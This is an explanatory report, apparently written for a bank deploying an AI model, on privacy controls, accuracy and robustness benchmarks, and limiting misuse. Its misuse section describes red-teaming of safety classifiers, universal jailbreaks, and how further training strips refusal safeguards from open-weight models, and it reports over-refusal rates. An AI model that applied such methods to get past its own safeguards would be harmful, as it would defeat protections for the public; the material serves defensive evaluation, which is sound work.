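It also does not protect a customer from a violent husband who has a valid login to their joint account. The bank needs a different rule for that case, such as not letting the assistant summarise where the other cardholder shops.

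Letters also need a check on the recipient, because the customer may see everything in her account and the merchant may not. To draft a letter about a disputed payment, the bank's software could give the assistant only the payment's date, amount and merchant. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes this kind of boundary, set by the audience and independent of the model. With a list of permitted fields, the model no longer has to judge which account details to share, a task on which the models in CIMemories did poorly. The list works less well for unusual letters, so the customer should still read each letter before sending it.

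### Cleaning data, scanning answers and unlearning

*We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher et al., 2025) reports interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe, conducted in 2024. The developers knew about most privacy controls but had adopted only a few, such as anonymisation, and they disagreed about which risks were most urgent. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that a deployer should ask its supplier which controls it uses.

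Models reproduce repeated text most readily, so deduplication, the removal of repeated passages from training data, is a sensible start. It also makes a differential privacy guarantee more meaningful because fewer people's data appears in several copies. It doesn't protect a string that appears only once, and simple methods miss copies with small changes.

Developers can also remove personal data before training. Software finds phone numbers and email addresses easily, but even a tool that catches 99% of ten million phone numbers in a web-scale dataset misses 100,000. It will also miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or a number, such as "the dentist in our village who went bankrupt".

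Scanning a model's answers for personal details is useful as a second check after the permission check, but a poor replacement for it. When an output scanner finds a personal detail, it can mask the detail, have the model generate a new answer, or refuse, as Wang and colleagues describe. But a scanner that blocks other people's account numbers would miss "the other J. Martin has $4,210", which contains no account number, and would block a letter that properly quotes a merchant's account number. Some scanners also have to wait for the complete answer, which slows the conversation.

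Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without the data is the surest way, but retraining a large model for every request is usually too expensive. Most methods therefore adjust the existing model until it stops producing the information. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), several earlier studies found that the "forgotten" knowledge came back after further training on related data.

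Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some tests teach the model the information again and then count it as recovered. They conclude that current tests may overstate or understate success. A fairer test would give the same further training to a model that had never seen the information. If the "unlearned" model learns it much faster, it had probably retained some of it.

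Even if a model unlearned data perfectly, the assistant built on it could still hold copies elsewhere. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing a model can't establish that data is gone from external stores or that it will stay gone after later updates. If a customer of the bank asks for deletion, her data may be in the account database, the search index, the logs, the assistant's memory and the developer's servers, and the bank has to trace it in all of them. The bank can avoid the hardest part, removing her data from a trained model, by never letting anyone train a model on customer records and by writing that ban into the contract.

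### When a model counts as anonymous

The bank's Irish customers have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, including a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. If a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous, its developer can distribute it without GDPR duties for the model. If the model isn't anonymous, people may have claims over it as well as the training data.

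In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. It told authorities to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The EDPB also expects deployers to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

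The extraction studies show why it is hard for a developer to meet this standard by reporting an average. A memorisation rate of 0.6% doesn't show that the risk is insignificant for the people whose data is in that 0.6%. Differential privacy is better evidence because it limits the risk for every record, but a regulator could still ask about people who appear in many records.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which set out what counts as anonymous and will replace guidance from 2014 once final. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the guidelines follow the EU Court of Justice in *EDPS v SRB* and treat anonymity as relative. The same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If the bank replaces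 names with codes before sending records to the developer, the records remain personal data for the bank, which holds the key. They might be anonymous for the developer, but probably not if they still contain payment notes and a precise history of where someone shops.

The definition of personal data may also change, as the European Commission has proposed a new one. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, expressed "marked unease" at the proposal, the National Law Review reports. Separate EDPB draft guidelines from July cover collecting web pages to train generative AI. Secure Privacy's *EDPB Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, a vendor's guide, notes that they build on the 2024 opinion and practically rule out consent as a legal basis for large-scale collection. That leaves developers with "legitimate interest",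 which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they collect.

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires the bank to safeguard customers' information and explain how it shares it. NIST's Privacy Framework is voluntary and broader. Version 1.1, released in December 2026, has a new section on AI that includes models' ability to infer sensitive details, according to *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026). The framework's Core lists what an organisation can do, from identifying data and risks to communicating with the people concerned. Its Profiles compare current practice with a target, and its Tiers help an organisation judge whether its processes and resources are sufficient.

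For the bank, a current profile might record that the developer keeps prompts for 30 days and that the assistant receives 12 months of transactions for every question. The target might be that the developer stores no prompts and the assistant receives only the transactions that the question concerns. The framework also covers harm to people even where an organisation complies with the law and nobody has broken into its systems, so the bank's assessment should include the joint account.

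## Assessing and improving robustness

An assistant that treats customers equally and keeps their records private can still quote the wrong fee. For the bank, robustness means that the assistant stays correct and consistent in ordinary use when the wording, language, conversation length, source documents or model version changes. Many researchers define robustness more broadly. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) also include resistance to attacks and fairness under pressure. They observe that studies are hard to compare because there is no standard definition. The bank treats deliberate attacks as a security matter because they need different tests.

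The bank should count errors of fact, errors against a supplied source and instability separately, because an answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. An error of fact is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong limit for deposit insurance. An error against a supplied source occurs when, for example, the fee policy in the model's input lists a $25 fee and the reply gives $35. Instability means that the answer to the same question changes, either over time, such as from $25 in the morning to $35 in the afternoon, or with the customer's phrasing. If retrieval supplies last year's leaflet, the assistant may quote it faithfully, give the same answer every time, and still be wrong about today's fee.

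### Errors of fact and errors against a source

The hallucination rates of 22% to 94% that Stanford HAI reports for 26 models are easy to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the benchmark behind them. Models answer expert-level questions from memory, with an instruction to abstain unless they are confident. The benchmark has two main measures:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

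net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The first formula leaves out right answers, so it doesn't give the chance that an answer is wrong. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%). Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate of 26% but got only 16% of the questions right, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Its low rate means that it often abstained when it didn't know, which is useful, but customers still had no good reason to trust the answers it gave.

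Scores have risen a great deal since November 2025, when the best net score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, revised in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, with 79% of answers right and therefore about 12% wrong. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is real. Gemini 4 Carbon now has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, also has one of the lowest, at 8%, presumably because it abstains on nearly everything.

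The bank's assistant mostly answers from records and policies, so answers that don't match their source matter more. In the news-summary test described earlier, the lowest error rate was 1.8%, which is 18 times the bank's limit for wrong answers. The bank's rate should be lower because a reply about one fee contains far fewer statements than a summary, but the bank has to measure its own rate.

Customers also bring false beliefs. KaBLE, the test of knowledge and belief described earlier, is separate from AA-Omniscience, although Stanford HAI's summary conflates them. Newer models in the test were 95% accurate on false beliefs attributed to someone else and 62.6% accurate on those attributed to the user. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on users' false ones. None of these models is recent, so the bank should run its own version. It could have test customers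 say "I thought the fee was $15" when the record says $25, and check that the reply acknowledges the belief and gives the recorded figure.

### Changes in wording and model version

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 easy questions. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family repeats one task with small changes, such as different names or a different order of clauses. Every model answered every question six times. If *c* of *n* runs are right, the chance that *k* runs picked at random are all right is

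C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A model that gets five of six runs right has an accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four of its runs are all right is only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The family score multiplies this chance across the four questions, so it measures how often a model would get all 16 answers right.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single runs and had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time, but its family score was only 63.0%. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one version of a question was a poor predictor of failing the others, so a bank that tests only one wording of each question will miss many failures.

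These scores don't predict how often a bank's assistant will be wrong. The researchers chose questions that had already made some model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the text-only families, the top nine models scored 83% to 97%. But 8% of the wrong answers were text errors in which the model missed a changed detail and either answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A bank's assistant could make the same mistake with a fee policy that has an unusual exception.

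Upgrading to a newer model doesn't always help. At the highest reasoning effort, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At low effort, the newer model's score fell by at least 18 points, to about 74% at most, while the older model's fell by only 2.5 points, to about 81%. Sampling error could explain part of the gap between them at low effort. A bank that uses low effort to save money could therefore get a less reliable assistant by upgrading, so it should test the new version at the setting it will use.

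### Long conversations

Few customers state everything in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 tasks, including coding, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The average score of the fifteen models tested fell to 65%, from about 90% with complete instructions.

To check that splitting the tasks hadn't lost information, Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces in one message. The models kept 95% of their original performance, so the conversation itself caused most of the drop. Performance in good runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their earlier mistakes. A two-message conversation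 was enough to cause this.

Two simple remedies were not enough. The first was to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This nearly removed GPT-4o's variation on complete instructions, but a gap of about 30 points remained in conversations. The second was to repeat all of the user's earlier messages at each turn, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it reached with complete instructions.

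The models are old, but newer studies find the same problem. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), retrieval doesn't remove it. Some systems did worse as soon as a question became a series of conversational clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. But at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy, and merging the conversation into one question closed the gap completely for some retrieval methods.

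In medicine, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored answers to real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25 points by the second follow-up. This is weaker evidence than a comparison on identical tasks, because follow-up questions may simply be harder. A model can also undo its own correct work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised code over eight turns. Between 40% and 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

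The bank can adapt these designs with little work. It could take 200 questions that the assistant answers correctly in one message, split each across four messages, and count how many answers become wrong. Near the end of some conversations, it should also return to an earlier question about a fee and check whether the assistant's correct answer has changed.

### Why models guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well will sometimes hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing two tasks: producing a true statement and recognising one. Suppose someone used a model to sort a list of statements, half of them valid and half false, and it put 10% in the wrong group. Under the paper's assumptions, the same model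 will produce errors at a rate of roughly 20% or more:

rate of errors produced ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

Sorting mistakes are unavoidable for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. Under accuracy-only scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. A developer that selects models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

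Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. One that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 and should answer.

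The main objection is that this changes the incentive without making the model's confidence more accurate. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow such thresholds, and suggest checking the models' accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong closing time matters less than a wrong repayment charge. A third problem is that abstaining can score too well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth of 36 in the original AA-Omniscience results.

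AA-Omniscience is a partial test of the proposal. It deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, though it doesn't tell models the threshold. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first under this scoring because it guessed less. Later gains in the top scores seem to come from more knowledge rather than less guessing. Of the questions it didn't get right, Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 49% wrongly, and Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 57% wrongly on the newer question set. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% shows that models can guess much less.

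### Controls and how they fail

With retrieval, the model doesn't have to rely on memory, but retrieval fails when the software fetches the wrong document or an old one. The bank can give every version of its fee policy a start and an end date and have the software exclude expired versions. Follow-up questions are harder to search for, because a question like "What about the other one?" doesn't name its subject. The software should first rewrite the conversation as a complete question. This kind of merging worked for some methods in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that has learned to guess may still guess when a search finds nothing useful. If no policy passage fits the question well, the bank's software should pass the customer to staff without querying the model.

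A source check compares each statement in a draft reply with the retrieved text, usually with a second model. Suppose that 5,000 of the bank's million monthly replies contradict their source, and that the checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would miss 1,000 wrong replies, which is exactly the bank's limit, and stop 23,900 replies, including 19,900 flagged by mistake. Having the model try again costs little, but staff would need about 200 hours a month to read all the stopped replies at 30 seconds each. The checker will approve a reply that matches an outdated leaflet, and it may misread an ambiguous policy in the same way as the first model.

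Some testers now treat material hallucinations as disqualifying. In a benchmark of 120 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each document an agent produces against the task's sources. Work with such an error gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

Repeated sampling detects instability. The software sends the model the same question several times and compares the fees or dates in the answers, ignoring differences in wording. If the model gives one particular wrong fee 30% of the time and the right fee otherwise, the probability that five samples disagree is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or 83%. If the model gives the same wrong fee every time, the check finds nothing. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, these consistent failures made up about half of the problem. Five samples also cost about five times as much as one, so the bank might use them only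 for replies that state a rule. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more correct, so the check would catch fewer errors.

The bank can also narrow the assistant's tasks. It can limit the assistant to topics the bank has tested and have it confirm details before answering, for example by asking "Do you mean the $25 overdraft fee on 12 March?" The bank can also break a long request into steps that don't depend on each other. When Laban and Hayashi tested models on this kind of task, a translation that arrived two sentences at a time, the models lost almost no accuracy. But if the limits are too tight, the assistant refuses harmless questions and customers go back to phoning the bank.

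Ordinary code is the best control for amounts. The model names the item the customer wants, such as "overdraft fee", and the software inserts the figure from the account system. Kelly and colleagues recorded 132 cases in which models made mistakes while following a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different one. Most of the 132 came from the smallest models, which a bank may well choose for a chat service because they are cheap. Code prevents this kind of mistake, though the model can still pick the wrong account or explain a correct figure badly.

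### Human review that becomes approval

Human review tends to weaken as the assistant gets better, even though it seems the safest control. At the bank's limit, 1 reply in 1,000 is wrong, so a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each reply sees 960 replies and about one error in an eight-hour day. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and the bank's records would still show that a person had approved every reply. Reviewers who see so few errors easily come to trust the machine's output, a tendency called automation bias.

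The bank can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting wrong replies among the real ones, then removing the planted ones before they reach customers. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, review reduces 1,000 real errors to about 600 and takes 8,333 hours of work a month. Reviewers will probably do better if they see the policy passage beside the reply, or write down the fee before they see the assistant's figure. Sending them only doubtful cases also helps, because errors are common enough there to hold their attention.

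### An abstention threshold for the bank

To decide which cases are doubtful, the bank compares the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer costs $25 to correct and refund, and passing a question to staff costs $5. The assistant should answer only if the expected cost of an error is below $5:

(1 − *p*) × $25 < $5, so *p* > 80%

A threshold of 80% corresponds to a penalty of 4 points in the scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues. The bank then tests how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence, with these invented results:

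| Assistant's confidence | Conversations a month | Share right | Wrong answers if it replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 950,000 | 99.97% | 285 |
| 95% to 99% | 30,000 | 98% | 600 |
| 80% to 95% | 15,000 | 90% | 1,500 |
| Below 80% | 5,000 | 60% | 2,000 |

With a threshold of 80%, the assistant gives 2,385 wrong answers a month and passes 5,000 questions to staff, for a total cost of $84,625. This is the cheapest threshold in the table, but it exceeds the bank's limit of 1,000 wrong answers. At 95%, wrong answers fall to 885, which is within the limit, but staff receive 20,000 questions and the total cost rises to $122,125.

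The bank should choose 95%. Keeping to its limit costs an extra $37,500 a month. The higher threshold treats a wrong answer as a loss of $100 instead of $25, which is reasonable because the $25 leaves out much of what customers lose. Most of the customers who asked the 20,000 questions will wait for staff unnecessarily, since the assistant would have answered 16,500 correctly. But staff who check its drafts for these questions will find an error in about one of every six, often enough to keep them reading the drafts carefully. Where a mistake could cost a customer $1,000, as with an early-repayment charge, the same formula gives a threshold of 99.5%, and the bank would do better to leave the answer to code or staff.

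All this depends on a trustworthy measure of confidence. The bank can combine the agreement among repeated samples with the source checker's score, but it shouldn't simply ask the model how sure it is. It can then test whether answers rated at 95% are right that often. For the top row of the table, it needs about 10,000 cases without an error to rule out an error rate above 0.03%. Testing that many is practical only where code can mark the answers. The bank has to repeat the test after every model update. It should also count abstentions by language group, because an assistant with lower confidence scores on messages in dialect will send those customers to the queue more often.

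### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain consistent performance throughout their lives. It sets no numerical minimum. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to assess it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to this resilience. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

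Unlike the bank's assistant, the proposed tool for judging whether a customer can afford a larger overdraft would be high-risk, so the bank would have to declare how accurate it is. A reader would learn little from a figure of 98% unless the bank also stated whether it had counted abstentions as errors, how many times it had asked each question, and whether it had tested single messages or whole conversations.

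## Limiting misuse by users

Most people who ask the bank's assistant for a letter want to settle a real dispute, but a few may want help committing fraud. Making the assistant more accurate doesn't prevent this misuse, and a more capable assistant is more useful to a fraudster.

Misuse can be hard to recognise. A fraudulent letter needs only ordinary persuasive writing, and the request for it may look like an honest one. The harm of sexual images of real people depends on consent, which the software can't verify. A criminal and a security tester may ask for the same malicious code. Requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons are presumably very rare, but a single success could kill many people.

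The bank can avoid much of this by limiting what the assistant does. Customers don't need images, code or chemistry from a bank, so the assistant can decline all such requests with little loss to them. Fraud would still be a risk, but a fraudster can get a persuasive letter from any general chatbot. The bank should therefore worry most about what only its own assistant can provide, such as a letter confirming to a landlord that an account holds $40,000 when it holds $400. The bank can prevent that by having its software insert the balance from the account record.

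### Assessing misuse

Testers need a written policy before they can count failures. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe one used at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their "constitution" lists permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. They consider the permitted list essential for avoiding over-refusal (declining harmless requests). The bank's policy could permit letters that dispute a payment and forbid letters that misstate a balance.

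To test each line, the bank then pairs every harmful request with a harmless one in similar words, such as a question about how to recognise a fake letter from a bank. It reports how many harmful requests the assistant helped with and how many harmless ones it refused. Without the harmless requests, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. AILuminate, the industry benchmark described earlier, can supplement these tests for general hazards.

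Expert red-teamers look for ways around the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden CBRN questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be ready for customers. One apparent success came from a programming error that let text through after the filter had flagged it. Testers therefore have to attack the whole deployed system as well as the filter.

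Universal jailbreaks matter most because a novice needs correct help at many steps and can't check the answers. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps and a novice has an independent 50% chance of getting usable help with each. The chance of getting usable help with all ten is about 0.1%. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are no longer independent, because whatever works at one step probably works at the next.

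How much an answer matters also depends on what the user could have done without it. Uplift studies measure this by giving one group the model and a search engine and another group only the search engine, then comparing how many people in each group complete a task. In dangerous fields, participants do a harmless substitute task. Such studies need many participants. If 12 of 50 people succeed with the model and 7 of 50 without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25, so the result is compatible with both no uplift and a large one. Methods are still developing, and the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

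### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage contained fewer than two such terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then check whether the rest actually concerned the unwanted topic. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

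O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions on biology related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. When the questions offered no list of options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the biological knowledge back, using about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. This was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

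Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone placed in their input. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore explain what it finds, although O'Brien and colleagues note that this probably gives little extra help to a user who could run the same search. Adding "circuit breaking", later training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, made the models much worse at using such information. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information.

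Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful tendencies. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without the model learning any particular fact. If they are right, filtering won't do much to prevent fraud, because a model that can write a good letter to a debtor can also write a good scam. Their models were small by current standards, and their multiple-choice questions on related biology were only a rough measure of danger.

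### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and then usually add preference training. Wang and colleagues point out that such later training can cost less than cleaning an enormous dataset and keeps the dataset's useful information. The examples have to be balanced. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* that overly cautious examples cause over-refusal and permissive ones weaken the safeguard.

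Refusal training works well against direct requests but much less well against jailbreaks. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model without added classifiers refused 14% of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%. All the requests in this test were jailbreaks, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of how often the model refuses a plain harmful request.

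### Input and output classifiers

Sharma and colleagues used a model to generate harmful and harmless examples for each rule in the constitution, then automatically created more by translating them, rewording them and applying known kinds of jailbreak. They trained one classifier on these examples to check the user's request and another to check the answer. The second classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer before it is complete.

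Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

The 2026 successor is much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself. To save computing power, they put a cheap first check in front of it. In the final version, this is a probe, which calculates a score from the guarded model's own activations:

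score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The model has already computed **h** to write its answer, so the score takes almost no extra computation. The software averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

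Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
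| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Computing costs have clearly fallen, and Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1%. The evidence that security improved is weaker. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three newer versions, which is better evidence of an improvement, but the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

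Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop is only about 32% when compared with the rebuilt version in the table. Encouragingly, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. All these results concern CBRN weapons, so the bank can't assume that a fraud classifier would do as well.

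### Why most flags are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the bank's million monthly conversations is an attempt at fraud. The bank installs a filter that catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of roughly 5,100 flags, fewer than 2% are correct. In general, if *b* is the share of harmful conversations, *s* the share of them that the filter catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

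share of flags that are correct = *bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When *b* is very small, the false-positive rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *s*. Raising *s* from 95% to 100% would add five correct flags, while cutting *f* from 0.5% to 0.05% would remove about 4,500 false ones.

The bank could instead use a first filter that takes little compute, followed by a stricter second check. Suppose the first filter passes on 98% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. The second check runs only on those conversations, and it catches 97% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

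| | One filter | Cheap filter, then strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach the second check | None | 50,093 |
| Harmful conversations flagged at the end | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations flagged at the end | 5,000 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 28% |
| Staff time at five minutes a flag | 425 hours | 29 hours |

The first filter has to flag conversations readily because any harmful ones it misses never reach the second check. The gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Harmless conversations reach the second check because they look suspicious, as when a customer asks about a scam she has just suffered, so the second check may wrongly flag them too. The bank should measure the second check's false-positive rate on those conversations, not on ordinary traffic. If that check wrongly flagged 10% of them, the bank would be back to 5,000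 false flags.

In Anthropic's tests, replacing one classifier with two in a two-stage design cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 but barely changed the refusal rate, which fell from 0.038% to 0.036%. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage in that version and 5.5% in the final one.

The bank's response to a flag should reflect how often flags are correct. With the single filter, freezing every flagged account would lock out about 50 honest customers for each fraudster. Passing the letter to an employee instead would only delay it.

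### Identity checks, tiers, limits and bans

A persistent user has many chances to get past a classifier that evaluates each conversation separately. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and a fraudster makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. If the bank blocks the account after the second flag, that chance falls to about 10%.

Honest customers can also accumulate flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 1 in 220 customers who have 20 conversations a year would get at least two false flags. The real share could be higher, because the same people tend to be flagged by mistake repeatedly, such as an accountant who often asks about suspicious payments. An employee should therefore read the conversations before the bank closes an account, and the customer should be able to appeal.

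A ban only works if the user can't easily return. The bank checks identity documents before it opens an account, so a banned customer can't sign up again with just a new email address, as might be possible with a public chatbot. But a fraudster may be using a stolen login, in which case closing the account would punish the victim. The bank should therefore confirm who is using an account before closing it.

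Rate limits slow down people who search for a weakness. The customer in the earlier example had an 87% chance of finding a wording that gets a forbidden waiver, because he could try 200 wordings. If the bank allows three waiver requests a month, his chance falls to about 3% a month, though it still reaches 30% over a year. The limit has to apply to each customer rather than each conversation, or he could start a new conversation to get around it. A limit per customer doesn't help if a thousand customers each try a trick once, so the bank also needs its daily halt on waivers. These calculations rest on simple assumptions, and the bank would have to check them against its own records.

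Tiered access lets trusted users do more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining it with data filtering. A developer could train a model without certain dangerous knowledge, then let it consult a database of that knowledge only for trusted users, such as biologists with a legitimate need. This would work because filtered models can still use any text in their input, which O'Brien and colleagues had identified as a weakness. The bank could similarly offer balance confirmation letters only to customers whose accounts have been open for six months.

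### What happens when developers release the weights

Almost all these controls work only when users reach the model through software that someone else runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without classifiers, log-ins or rate limits. The developer can't see the conversations, ban the user or recall the copies.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, but a user can undo it with further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards are consistently undone by several hundred or fewer steps of further training. In their tests, even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not restore the biology knowledge missing from models trained on filtered data.

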